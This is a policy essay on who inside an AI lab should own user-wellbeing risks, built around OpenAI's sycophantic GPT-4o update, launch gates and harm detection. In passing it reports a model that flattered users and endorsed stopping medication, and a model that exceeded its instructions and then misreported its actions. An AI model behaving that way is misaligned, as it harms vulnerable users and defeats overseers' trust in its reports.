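The first line is the people who build and run the product. They manage its risks as part of their ordinary work, and the executives in charge of product or research are ultimately responsible. The second line gives the first line expert help and monitors and challenges its work. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that checks the other two lines and reports to the board.

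For emotional reliance, the first line would include post-training, product and the named executive. A small wellbeing unit with clinicians could be the second line, and internal auditors would check whether the arrangement worked. Nobody would need to pass all five tests alone, because the executive would have the power, the clinicians the knowledge, and the auditors the most independence.

Schuett might object to the wellbeing unit because a new team for AI risks could diffuse responsibility. He would give second-line work mainly to a company's existing risk and legal teams. He also notes that safety and ethics teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. But he was writing about AI risks in general, and few corporate risk managers can tell a harmful attachment from a harmless one. A lab could address most of his concern by stating explicitly that the unit has a duty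 to challenge the executive.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces harm. The nearest evidence was about auditing alone. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics say that extra lines create a false sense of security, since each group can rely on the others. Ownership should prevent this diffusion of responsibility, so the lines help only if one person still answers for the result.

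AI developers' published safety frameworks included little of this structure in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 12 of them a median score of 20% for risk governance. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. These frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, and a company may have auditors it doesn't mention. But since labs publish so little about who oversees their handling of catastrophic risks, outsiders should not assume that anyone does so for user wellbeing.

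### Disagreements about a strong owner

Some people worry that work on wellbeing would draw effort away from catastrophic risks, because distressed users, journalists and lawsuits require prompt responses, while a catastrophe may never happen. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its framework narrow. An executive may also tolerate only so many delayed launches, so a safety team that delays one over flattery might find it harder to delay the next over cyberattack risks.

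Wellbeing and frontier safety teams do much of the same technical work. Both need to test models over long conversations, find rare failures among millions of ordinary answers and notice when a model tells people what they want to hear. Wellbeing work also gives researchers practice with harms that are already happening, so they can check whether their tests predicted them. The overlap doesn't extend to clinical judgement and individual cases, which teach researchers little about biological weapons. It therefore makes sense for the two teams to share tests and tools, but not for frontier safety staff to handle users in crisis. Labs don't seem to publish how staff divide their time, so it is hard to know how much either kind of work displaces the other.

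A second disagreement is whether safety staff should sit inside product teams, much as OpenAI put them under research in July 2026. Studies of ethics staff give the idea some support. Those who worked closely with product teams knew more about upcoming work, and Ali's interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage than just before launch.

Wellbeing staff who work closely with a product team may come to think like the people they are supposed to challenge. Schuett cites this as a past failure of the second line of defence in finance, where risk staff were too close to the people seeking profits. NASA's safety office had a related weakness before the *Columbia* accident, because it depended on the shuttle programme for money. A sensible compromise is for wellbeing staff to work with the product team every day while someone outside it sets their pay, budget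 and promotions. Product staff may be more guarded with colleagues who report elsewhere, but that seems a smaller problem than having reviewers who can't object without risking their pay or promotion.

The hardest objection to a strong owner is that they would override adults' choices. They will have to explain a suicide, but probably not why thousands of people lost a companion they valued, so a cautious owner may restrict too much. Detection errors make this worse because signs of heightened attachment, like those of psychosis, are so rare that even a good detector could mostly flag the wrong people. An owner who cut off every flagged user would interrupt many of them needlessly.

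These errors are a good argument for mild measures, such as reminders that users can dismiss. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact, which leaves the decision with the user. But a person who is losing touch with reality may not be able to judge what they need, so optional tools aren't enough. Adults would also be influenced without an owner, because someone at the lab already decides how warm the chatbot is and what it remembers. The owner should be accountable for needless restrictions as well as missed harms, and the lab should measure both.

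### A responsibility table for emotional reliance

The table below shows how a lab could divide the work on emotional reliance in long conversations. The named executive answers for the overall result. Each task has exactly one accountable owner, though one person may own several tasks.

| Task | Accountable owner | What the owner must produce | Who helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Head of the wellbeing unit | A description of harmful reliance, with examples of harmless companionship | Clinicians, model behaviour team, users |
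| Measure | Head of safety testing | Test results for long conversations, compared with the previous model | Wellbeing unit |
| Train | Head of post-training | A model that stays within the agreed limit | Model behaviour team |
| Approve launch | Named executive | A dated decision with reasons | Heads of product, testing and wellbeing |
| Monitor | Head of trust and safety | Regular estimates of reliance among real users | Data scientists, privacy lawyers |
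| Escalate | Clinical lead | A decision on each serious case that reviewers pass up | Trust and safety reviewers |
| Review | Head of internal audit | An account of which decisions failed and who made them | Outside clinicians |
| Report | Head of policy | Figures for the board and the public on fixed dates | Legal, trust and safety |

Different people define the target, test the model and train it, so that nobody can make the model look better by changing the target or the test. The head of testing will probably have to build new tests, because Deng and colleagues found that people working on conversational AI had trouble assessing emotional manipulation with existing tools. The head of trust and safety can't simply wait for complaints. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), cumulative harms such as psychological addiction and isolation are unlikely to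 show up in public incident reports.

This example uses invented figures to show how the table might work for a new model that remembers past chats. The head of the wellbeing unit has decided that the model may encourage users to put it before their friends in at most 5% of simulated month-long relationships. The head of testing runs 1,000 simulations and finds 90 failures, compared with 40 for the old model. The head of post-training spends three weeks retraining the model, which cuts the failures to 45.

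The measured rate is 4.5%, just inside the limit, but with 1,000 simulations the true rate could easily be from about 3% to 6%. The head of testing has to tell the executive about this uncertainty. The head of product wants to launch before a competitor does. The executive can order more tests or accept the uncertainty, but has to sign the decision and give reasons.

Suppose the executive approves the launch, and the monitoring team's estimate of the share of weekly users showing signs of heightened attachment then rises from 0.15% to 0.20%. With 800 million weekly users, that is 400,000 more people. The head of trust and safety reports the rise, and the clinical lead decides what to do about the most serious cases. The auditors check whether the tests missed something or the executive ignored a warning, while the head of policy publishes the new figure. The rise may have another cause, such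 as a change in who uses the chatbot, but everyone already knows who is responsible for finding it.

### Finding tasks without a working owner

The table may not match what people do. To check, a lab can ask the head of each team, separately and in writing, who is accountable for each of the eight tasks. Schuett describes gaps that arise when nobody is responsible for a risk, when two teams each assume the other is, or when the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time to manage it.

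| Fault | What the team heads write | Follow-up question | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No owner | Blanks, guesses or the name of someone who has left | Who last did this task, and when? | The executive appoints someone or takes the task |
| Two owners | Two different names, or two teams that name each other | Who decides if they disagree? | One becomes the owner and the other an adviser |
| Owner without power or budget | The same name every time | What has this person changed, stopped or paid for without asking permission? | The executive gives them the means or moves the task to someone who has them |

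From the outside, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance appears to have had no owner since Andrea Vallone and Johannes Heidecke left. Its mental health work in 2025 appears to have had two owners, Simo and Heidecke. The company may have privately decided who owned each.

An owner's lack of power is the hardest fault to spot, because everyone agrees on who the owner is. An owner who has never delayed a launch may have had no reason to, so it also helps to ask what they have requested, who refused and why. The owner's budget should cover the tasks they own. For example, a head of testing who needs 200 hours of clinicians' time should not have to persuade the product team to pay for it.

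A lab should also ask its wellbeing owner privately whether they could safely tell the chief executive to stop a launch. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he would have been the one to spot a problem near launch and would have had to blow the whistle without protection. The lab should repeat the whole check after every reorganisation, since a new reporting line can take away an owner's power without changing their title.

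## Giving the owner a say over training and launches

A lab makes most of the choices that affect user wellbeing before anyone asks whether a model is ready to launch. An owner who first sees the model at that point can delay it but can't do much to improve it, so they need a say while staff are training and testing it. They also need control of a launch gate, a check that lets them stop the release of any model or feature that doesn't pass.

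### How OpenAI trains and approves an update

OpenAI explained its process in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), a post published after a failed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI may have changed some of the steps since.

In the year after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff took a model that had finished its first large training run and trained it on examples of ideal answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correct or safe answers, and others reward answers users like. Staff choose the signals and decide how much each one counts.

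OpenAI staff often test small training changes separately, then combine them into one candidate model. They run fixed tests of the candidate's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also spend a lot of time talking to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to find faults that automatic tests miss. Safety tests could block a launch, but in spring 2025 they mostly covered malicious users, along with some questions about suicide and health. OpenAI tested for false claims and deception mainly to track its progress, not to block launches.

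If the candidate does well, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions and compares what they do. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers people prefer in side-by-side comparisons, and how they use the chatbot. OpenAI does not say in the post who then decides whether to launch.

A wellbeing owner could intervene at each stage. No lab is publicly known to give one person all the powers in this table.

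| Stage | What staff decide | What the owner should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | What to reward, and how much each signal counts | See new signals before training starts, and ask for a comparison model trained without them |
| Evaluations | Which tests the model must pass | Add tests, and set the limits before anyone sees the results |
| Expert trials | Whether a tester's unease matters | Require a written answer to every objection |
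| A/B test | Which version wins | Choose the measures of harm, and end the test early |
| Final decision | Whether to launch | Refuse or delay, with only the chief executive able to overrule |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing a GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to the New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted, engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in A/B tests preferred the answers from one of these versions, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

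HH also had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member said HH seemed off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, even though its written guidelines already instructed its models not to flatter users and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

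OpenAI launched HH anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Altman announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality, but users immediately complained about the flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more dangerous examples that users reported, including ChatGPT endorsing someone's decision to stop taking their medication.

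Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Staff meanwhile set up a war room to find out what had gone wrong.

They found part of the answer in a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, though each had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It has not published the weights it gave these signals, but invented scores can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a false belief and the model can either challenge it or agree with it.

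| Answer | Main reward | User approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the belief | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Agrees and flatters | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Training favours the flattering answer over the challenging one only when approval counts for more than 37.5% of the total. Several changes that each raise that share slightly could pass separate tests but together push it above 37.5%. An owner who reviewed each change separately would miss this, so they also need test results for a model with all the changes combined.

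OpenAI's rollback removed HH, the worst version, and returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The strange emails from users who thought ChatGPT uniquely understood them had also begun arriving in March, before OpenAI released HH. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

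### Where OpenAI's account and its employees' accounts differ

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy. Some worried more about changes in tone and style, and some felt the model was "slightly off". The employees who spoke to the New York Times remembered a more specific warning about excessive validation, and a Slack channel for discussing it.

Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed the problem on Slack but the formal test results recorded only a vague unease. OpenAI admitted in the same post that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But the company had a reason to say it missed the problem rather than overruled warnings about it, and the employees were speaking months later, after the outcome was known. The Slack messages would help settle the question, but they are not public.

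The accounts also differ on the cause. The employees blamed OpenAI for giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI gave a longer list of possible causes in what it called an early assessment, and said the chatbot's memory of past chats sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", but did not mention that this version was also too flattering.

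They agree on the facts that matter most for a launch gate: expert testers had doubts, OpenAI had no test that could confirm or dismiss those doubts, and it released the model because trial users approved of it. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what score the model had needed to pass. OpenAI does not appear to have answered either question publicly.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

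OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes. Its later system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, show some of the changes that followed.

| Promise in May 2025 | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | Unclear. The GPT-5.1 card has no separate sycophancy score, but it only supplements an earlier card |
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch | Partly visible. Tests for emotional reliance and mental health joined the safety review in October 2025, but the cards discussed below give no passing score for them |
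| Improve tests and A/B trials | Done. OpenAI added long conversations with simulated users, and measures harmful answers during A/B tests |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Unclear. The GPT-5.1 card reports no results from vibe checks |
| Add an optional "alpha" trial for interested users | Unclear. The GPT-5.1 card does not mention one |
| Check models better against its behaviour guidelines | Partly visible. In August 2026 OpenAI began publishing tests of its standards for teenagers |
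| Announce small updates and admit their known faults | Largely done. The cards for later updates disclose falls in wellbeing scores |

The new tests first appeared in OpenAI's October 2025 supplement to the GPT-5 system card and have continued since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from October 2026, include MentalHealthBench, the test set that OpenAI built with outside clinicians, and conversations with simulated users.

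It is harder to tell whether a bad result can stop a launch. OpenAI released two models whose scores had fallen, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update. The table compares each model with the version it replaced. Scores from the two months are not comparable because the November tests use a fixed set of difficult conversations, while the August tests use simulated users who respond to the model.

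| Release and test | Acceptable answers, old model | Acceptable answers, new model | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025: mental health | 94.4% | 88.3% | 5.6% to 11.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025: emotional reliance | 98.6% | 94.5% | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026: self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 3.3% to 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026: emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 1.1% to 3.9% |

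OpenAI called the November drops in scores slight. They look larger when measured by failure rate, which doubled for mental health and nearly quadrupled for emotional reliance. But GPT-5.1 Instant still did far better on these tests than the August 2025 version, which scored 25.1% for mental health and 68.8% for emotional reliance. The test conversations were also deliberately difficult.

The August 2026 decision is more troubling. The self-harm score fell by a statistically significant amount, meaning chance was unlikely to explain the drop, while the fall in the emotional reliance score was not significant. OpenAI launched the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in its trials with real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Yet in May 2025 it had promised to block launches over such warning signs "even when metrics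 like A/B testing look good".

OpenAI had some good arguments for launching. Its 2025 A/B test mainly measured whether users liked the model, but in 2026 it also checked for harmful answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on a separate self-harm test and made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than an earlier version of ChatGPT's model. Delaying it would have kept those improvements from users. But the card doesn't include the size of the trial, and a small one could easily have missed an increase in harmful answers.

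Voice models show a similar pattern. In a 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that its GPT-Live-1 voice model gave acceptable answers 82% of the time on tests of emotional reliance, which concern users who might grow attached to the model, down from 88% for the older voice model. Its score for illicit behaviour, which reflects how well it resists misuse, rose from 74% to 97%.

OpenAI does not appear to have withheld any model because of its scores for mental health or emotional reliance, though its launch gates do stop models for other reasons. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI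 shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before even the company's own staff could use it.

### The break reminder that stalled

A wellbeing owner also needs authority over features. OpenAI's safety researchers lacked it in 2025, when their idea for break reminders lapsed for months.

The idea followed OpenAI's month-long study with MIT, which linked the heaviest use to the worst outcomes. The heaviest users also had more emotional conversations, which sometimes included pet names and discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

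The colleagues had reason to doubt the study. It could not show that heavy use caused the harm, and it was far too small to provide evidence about the rarest harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI later estimated, the study's 981 participants would include fewer than one such person on average.

But OpenAI could have answered these doubts with an A/B test of the reminder. It could have shown the reminder to a random half of the people in very long sessions, then compared how long each group stayed and how each felt some weeks later. Random assignment would have split people who were already lonely about evenly between the groups. The test would have taken little effort and been easy to reverse, but the safety researchers needed the product team to run it. An owner with authority over both teams could have ordered the test without first winning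 the argument about the study.

ChatGPT was encouraging people to take breaks by November 2025, and OpenAI still listed the reminders among its protections in August 2026. The account of the delay comes from the article on the MIT Media Lab's site. The version of the New York Times investigation in Khaleej Times doesn't mention the delay, so this account needs more caution than the GPT-4o episode, whose main facts OpenAI confirmed.

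### The Expert Council and adult mode

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI had more prestige than the company's own researchers but no more power. On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He had not warned his staff, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' wellbeing, but it had already promised the feature publicly.

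In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its progress, and the members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to use it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming strong bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite their concerns.

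OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would give about 12 million of them access to adult mode. OpenAI replied that the system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

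OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it had higher priorities. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

The council's warning was only one of the reasons. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The council's advice was not enough in January, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would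 have been enough later without the technical trouble and the weak business case.

Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI's August system card mentions an extra safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from users. The feature is therefore on hold, but OpenAI has not ruled out releasing it later.

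A launch gate would have helped more if it had come before Altman's post. Once a chief executive has promised a feature to the public, stopping it means disappointing customers and admitting a mistake. A lab should require its wellbeing owner's approval before it announces a sensitive feature, and that approval should depend on specific conditions, such as a maximum error rate for age checks. The council could then advise the owner, who would have to answer its objections before the announcement.

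### Growth targets and "healthy engagement"

The owner will also face targets that discourage caution. The memo that accompanied Turley's "Code Orange" in October 2025, for example, included a goal of 5% more daily users. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and that they felt they had lost a friend. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could become friendlier again.

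OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they come back because this shows that the chatbot is useful. This defence is reasonable for most users. Someone who returns every day to practise Spanish is probably benefiting, and a company that ignored return visits would have trouble telling whether its product was useful.

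Figures on return visits don't show whether people found the chatbot useful or could not stay away from it. HH did well on daily returns, but users hated it within days. To show that engagement is healthy, OpenAI would need to combine return visits with another measure, such as whether heavy users say they are neglecting friends or sleep. It could also count growth towards the target only if signs of emotional reliance had not risen. The memo's publicly reported goals include neither.

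GPT-5.1 Instant came out on 12 November, about a month after Code Orange. OpenAI described it as more conversational than its predecessor, and it scored lower on emotional reliance. No public evidence shows that the growth target caused either change, and OpenAI may have begun the work before Turley's message. Still, an owner should have to explain in writing why a fall in the score was acceptable for a launch like this.

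### Why a small A/B test can miss a growing harm

A/B tests are useful for studying user wellbeing because they assign users to models at random. People who were already ill should be about equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference in harm probably comes from the model. But detecting rare harms requires very large groups.

A common formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

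n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of users who show signs of harm with the old model, and p₂ is the share with the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the models were equally safe, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real change from p₁ to p₂ four times in five.

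The table applies the formula to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. For comparison, it includes a hypothetical improvement in the share of users who return daily.

| Change with the new model | People needed in each group | Effect across 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Daily return rises from 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 16 million more people returning |
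| Signs of psychosis or mania double, from 0.07% to 0.14% | 33,600 | 560,000 more people each week |
| Signs of psychosis or mania rise by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084% | 616,000 | 112,000 more people each week |

Suppose a lab gives the new model to 10,000 people and keeps another 10,000 on the old one. It would have a good chance of detecting the two-point rise in daily returns. If the new model also doubled the rate of psychosis or mania, the lab would expect about 14 people with signs instead of 7, and have roughly a one-in-three chance of a significant result. If the rate rose by a fifth, the chance would be only about one in twenty. In that case, the product team would see a clear success while the safety team saw nothing unusual, even though the model could affect another 112,000 people a week after launch.

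A result of "no significant increase" is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the lab says how many people took part. Suppose each group of 10,000 contained exactly 7 people with signs of psychosis or mania. The new model would look no worse than the old one, but the 95% confidence interval for its relative rate would run from about a third of the old rate to nearly three times it. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that its early measurements had wide error bars because A/B tests are small and bad answers are rare.

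The figures in the table assume that the lab correctly identifies everyone with signs of harm. If its detector caught 99% of real cases but wrongly flagged 1% of other users, the lab would need about 364,000 people in each group, instead of 33,600, to detect a doubling.

A delusion may grow over weeks of conversation, so a trial that ends after a few days will miss most of it, however many people take part. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If a more flattering model pleases 99 people in 100 and leaves the other much worse off, overall satisfaction still rises.

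### What a launch gate should use instead

The gate should rely first on tests in which failure is common enough to measure. In OpenAI's August 2026 simulations, unacceptable answers about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. About 220 independent answers from each model would be enough to detect a change that large, by the same formula. A lab would need more in practice because answers within one conversation tend to resemble each other, but it could still run the test in a day without exposing real users to the model.

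The owner can't use simulations to determine how often real people will be harmed. A simulated user may behave unlike a person in crisis, and a model can improve on a test that its developers know well without improving elsewhere. So a worse result should lead to more investigation, not automatically to a permanent ban. When simulations show a clear increase in bad answers and a small trial shows no increase, the owner should generally give more weight to the simulations, because the trial was probably too small to detect the change.

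The owner should set limits before seeing the results, and compare each candidate with both the latest version and the best recent one. If staff compare it only with the latest version, they can approve a series of small declines, much as NASA came to accept more and more damage to the shuttle's seals. OpenAI's return to GG shows the same weakness. GG was better than HH, but no sycophancy test had shown that it was good enough to be the fallback. A lab should always keep an older version that has passed the current wellbeing tests and that it can restore within hours.

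Expert testers need a formal way to delay a launch. A feeling that a model is slightly off is enough reason to wait a week but not to cancel the model, and testers with an unlimited veto might block any change they disliked. With HH, OpenAI had to weigh a vague worry against impressive usage figures. The owner could have asked Model Behavior to write down what worried it and had someone build a quick test of how often the model praised bad ideas. If the test found nothing, the launch could have gone ahead.

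The gate must also cover changes that don't involve a new model. OpenAI reduced HH's flattery within hours by editing the system prompt, so a careless edit could increase it just as fast. According to Georgetown Law, one of OpenAI's model designers said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on the model's behaviour. New forms of memory can also change how a model treats a lonely user. Staff should be free to make an emergency change that reduces harm, as long as the owner reviews it afterwards.

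After a model passes these checks, the lab can release it in stages. It could give the new version to 616,000 people, keep the same number on the old version for comparison, and measure harm for several weeks. Both groups together would be about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, so a large lab has enough users to run the test. If the new model raised signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, about 86 more people in the first group would show them in a given week. That is a serious harm and a reason to run the simulations first, but a full launch would expose far more people and leave no group for comparison.

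The owner should decide in advance how often to look at the figures and what would end the trial. If staff check every day and stop at the first bad result, they will get many false alarms, and if they choose the date afterwards, they may pick one that suits them. A false alarm delays a product, but a missed harm may reach hundreds of thousands of people, so the owner should accept more false alarms in this trial than in an ordinary product test. Small labs can't recruit groups this large and will have to depend more on simulations and outside experts.

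A stricter gate can also harm users by delaying improvements. OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025 raised the share of acceptable answers on its mental health test from 25.1% to 94.4%. Every extra week of review would have left people in distress with the worse model for another week. Updates whose main purpose is to reduce harm should therefore have a faster route through the gate. That route should still include the tests, because a change that makes a model safer in one way may also make it colder or more dismissive.

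The owner will sometimes have to decide on a launch with conflicting evidence and no time to collect more. For each of these decisions, the owner should sign a short record of the test results, the objections, the size of any trial and the reason for going ahead or waiting. A chief executive who overrules the owner should sign it too. Such a record would have shown who released HH, a question Georgetown Law raised, and whether anyone had told that person about the discussion on Slack.

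## Detecting harm after release, escalating serious cases and reviewing them

Checks before launch will miss some harms, so a lab also has to look for users its chatbot is harming after release. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times. The New York Times, whose reporters wrote that account, later found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

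### What to search for

By November 2025 OpenAI had started searching conversations for suicide and self-harm. Anthropic similarly runs a classifier on claude.ai. Suicidal intent is probably the easiest of the main harms to search for, because many people state it.

A user experiencing mania can sound as if they are sharing good news. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might miss the danger and encourage the idea by responding with curiosity.

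A delusion may be easier to spot in the chatbot's replies than in the user's messages. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, says that in a typical delusional spiral, the chatbot encourages grandeur and uses affectionate language, while the user comes to believe it is sentient. A detector should therefore analyze both sides of the conversation and add up the signs for each user over weeks.

Keyword searches won't find most of these conversations. A user who writes that they were chosen to repair mathematics might not use any word on a blocklist. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recommends conceptual search, which uses AI to find an idea however the user words it (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

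Staff also need to look outside the conversations, at customer support complaints, letters from families and news reports. Morrin et al. (2026) propose a clinical surveillance system in which people volunteer their transcripts and researchers link these to the people's health outcomes. They also want safety researchers to measure how people change after a conversation, including how certain they are of a belief, whether they will consider evidence against it and how they sleep. A lab can't tell from its own logs which users went to hospital, so it would need linked health data like this to check whether its detector is based on the right signs.

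### How a detector's errors affect staffing, privacy and thresholds

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector with 95% sensitivity would flag 1.14 million of them and miss 60,000. If it also had 99% specificity, it would wrongly flag 1% of the other 798.8 million users, or about 8 million people. About one in eight of the 9.1 million people flagged each week would be a true case.

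If a reviewer needs five minutes for each person and can read for 30 hours a week, the lab would need about 25,000 reviewers. It could raise the detector's threshold to flag only people with stronger signs. The table compares the original threshold with two stricter ones. All the accuracy figures are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

| Sensitivity and specificity | People flagged each week | Share who are true cases | True cases missed | Reviewers needed |
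|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 99% | 9.1 million | 12% | 60,000 | 25,400 |
| 80% and 99.9% | 1.8 million | 55% | 240,000 | 4,900 |
| 50% and 99.99% | 680,000 | 88% | 600,000 | 1,900 |

Better software would help, but even a perfect detector would flag 1.2 million people a week and require about 3,300 reviewers. The lab therefore has to reserve human review for cases where a person's decision changes what happens, such as whether to alert a relative. Other steps can be automatic: OpenAI already reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models, and software can offer a helpline without anyone reading the conversation. Mistakes in these steps do the user little harm, so a low threshold makes sense, but any step that brings in another person needs a much higher one.

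Privacy is a further reason to limit human review. At the first setting in the table, reviewers would read the private conversations of about 8 million people a week who had shown no sign of suicidal planning. If false alarms were random, about 41% of users would have at least one in a year. In practice, they would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as novelists, nurses and those who write about past depression. Some of them, including people the chatbot was helping, might stop confiding in it if they knew reviewers were reading their conversations.

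Users may not know how much a lab scans. The heise online article *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reports that the German outlet asked OpenAI whether it scans all conversations, including those of subscribers whose chats it doesn't use for training, and was still waiting for an answer. A lab should tell users what it searches for and when a person may read their messages.

Missed cases are much harder to count than false alarms. At the first setting, only about one unflagged user in 13,000 would be a missed case, so reviewers would have to read a very large random sample to find even a few. Complaints and hospital records are an easier way to find them. When staff learn of a case this way, they should check whether the detector flagged the user and, if it didn't, find out why.

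### Who reads the alerts and who hears about them

In April 2026, OpenAI described how it handles suspected violence and other rule-breaking. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained reviewers assess it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal against a ban.

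For users who may harm themselves, OpenAI contacts families instead. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation when the company's systems detect that a teenager may be at risk. If the team finds signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. The company said it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. The alerts work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. The teenager can undo the link, but OpenAI will notify the parent.

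According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), adult users can name one adult to receive a similar alert, and that person has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims for a decision within an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no part of the user's conversation with ChatGPT.

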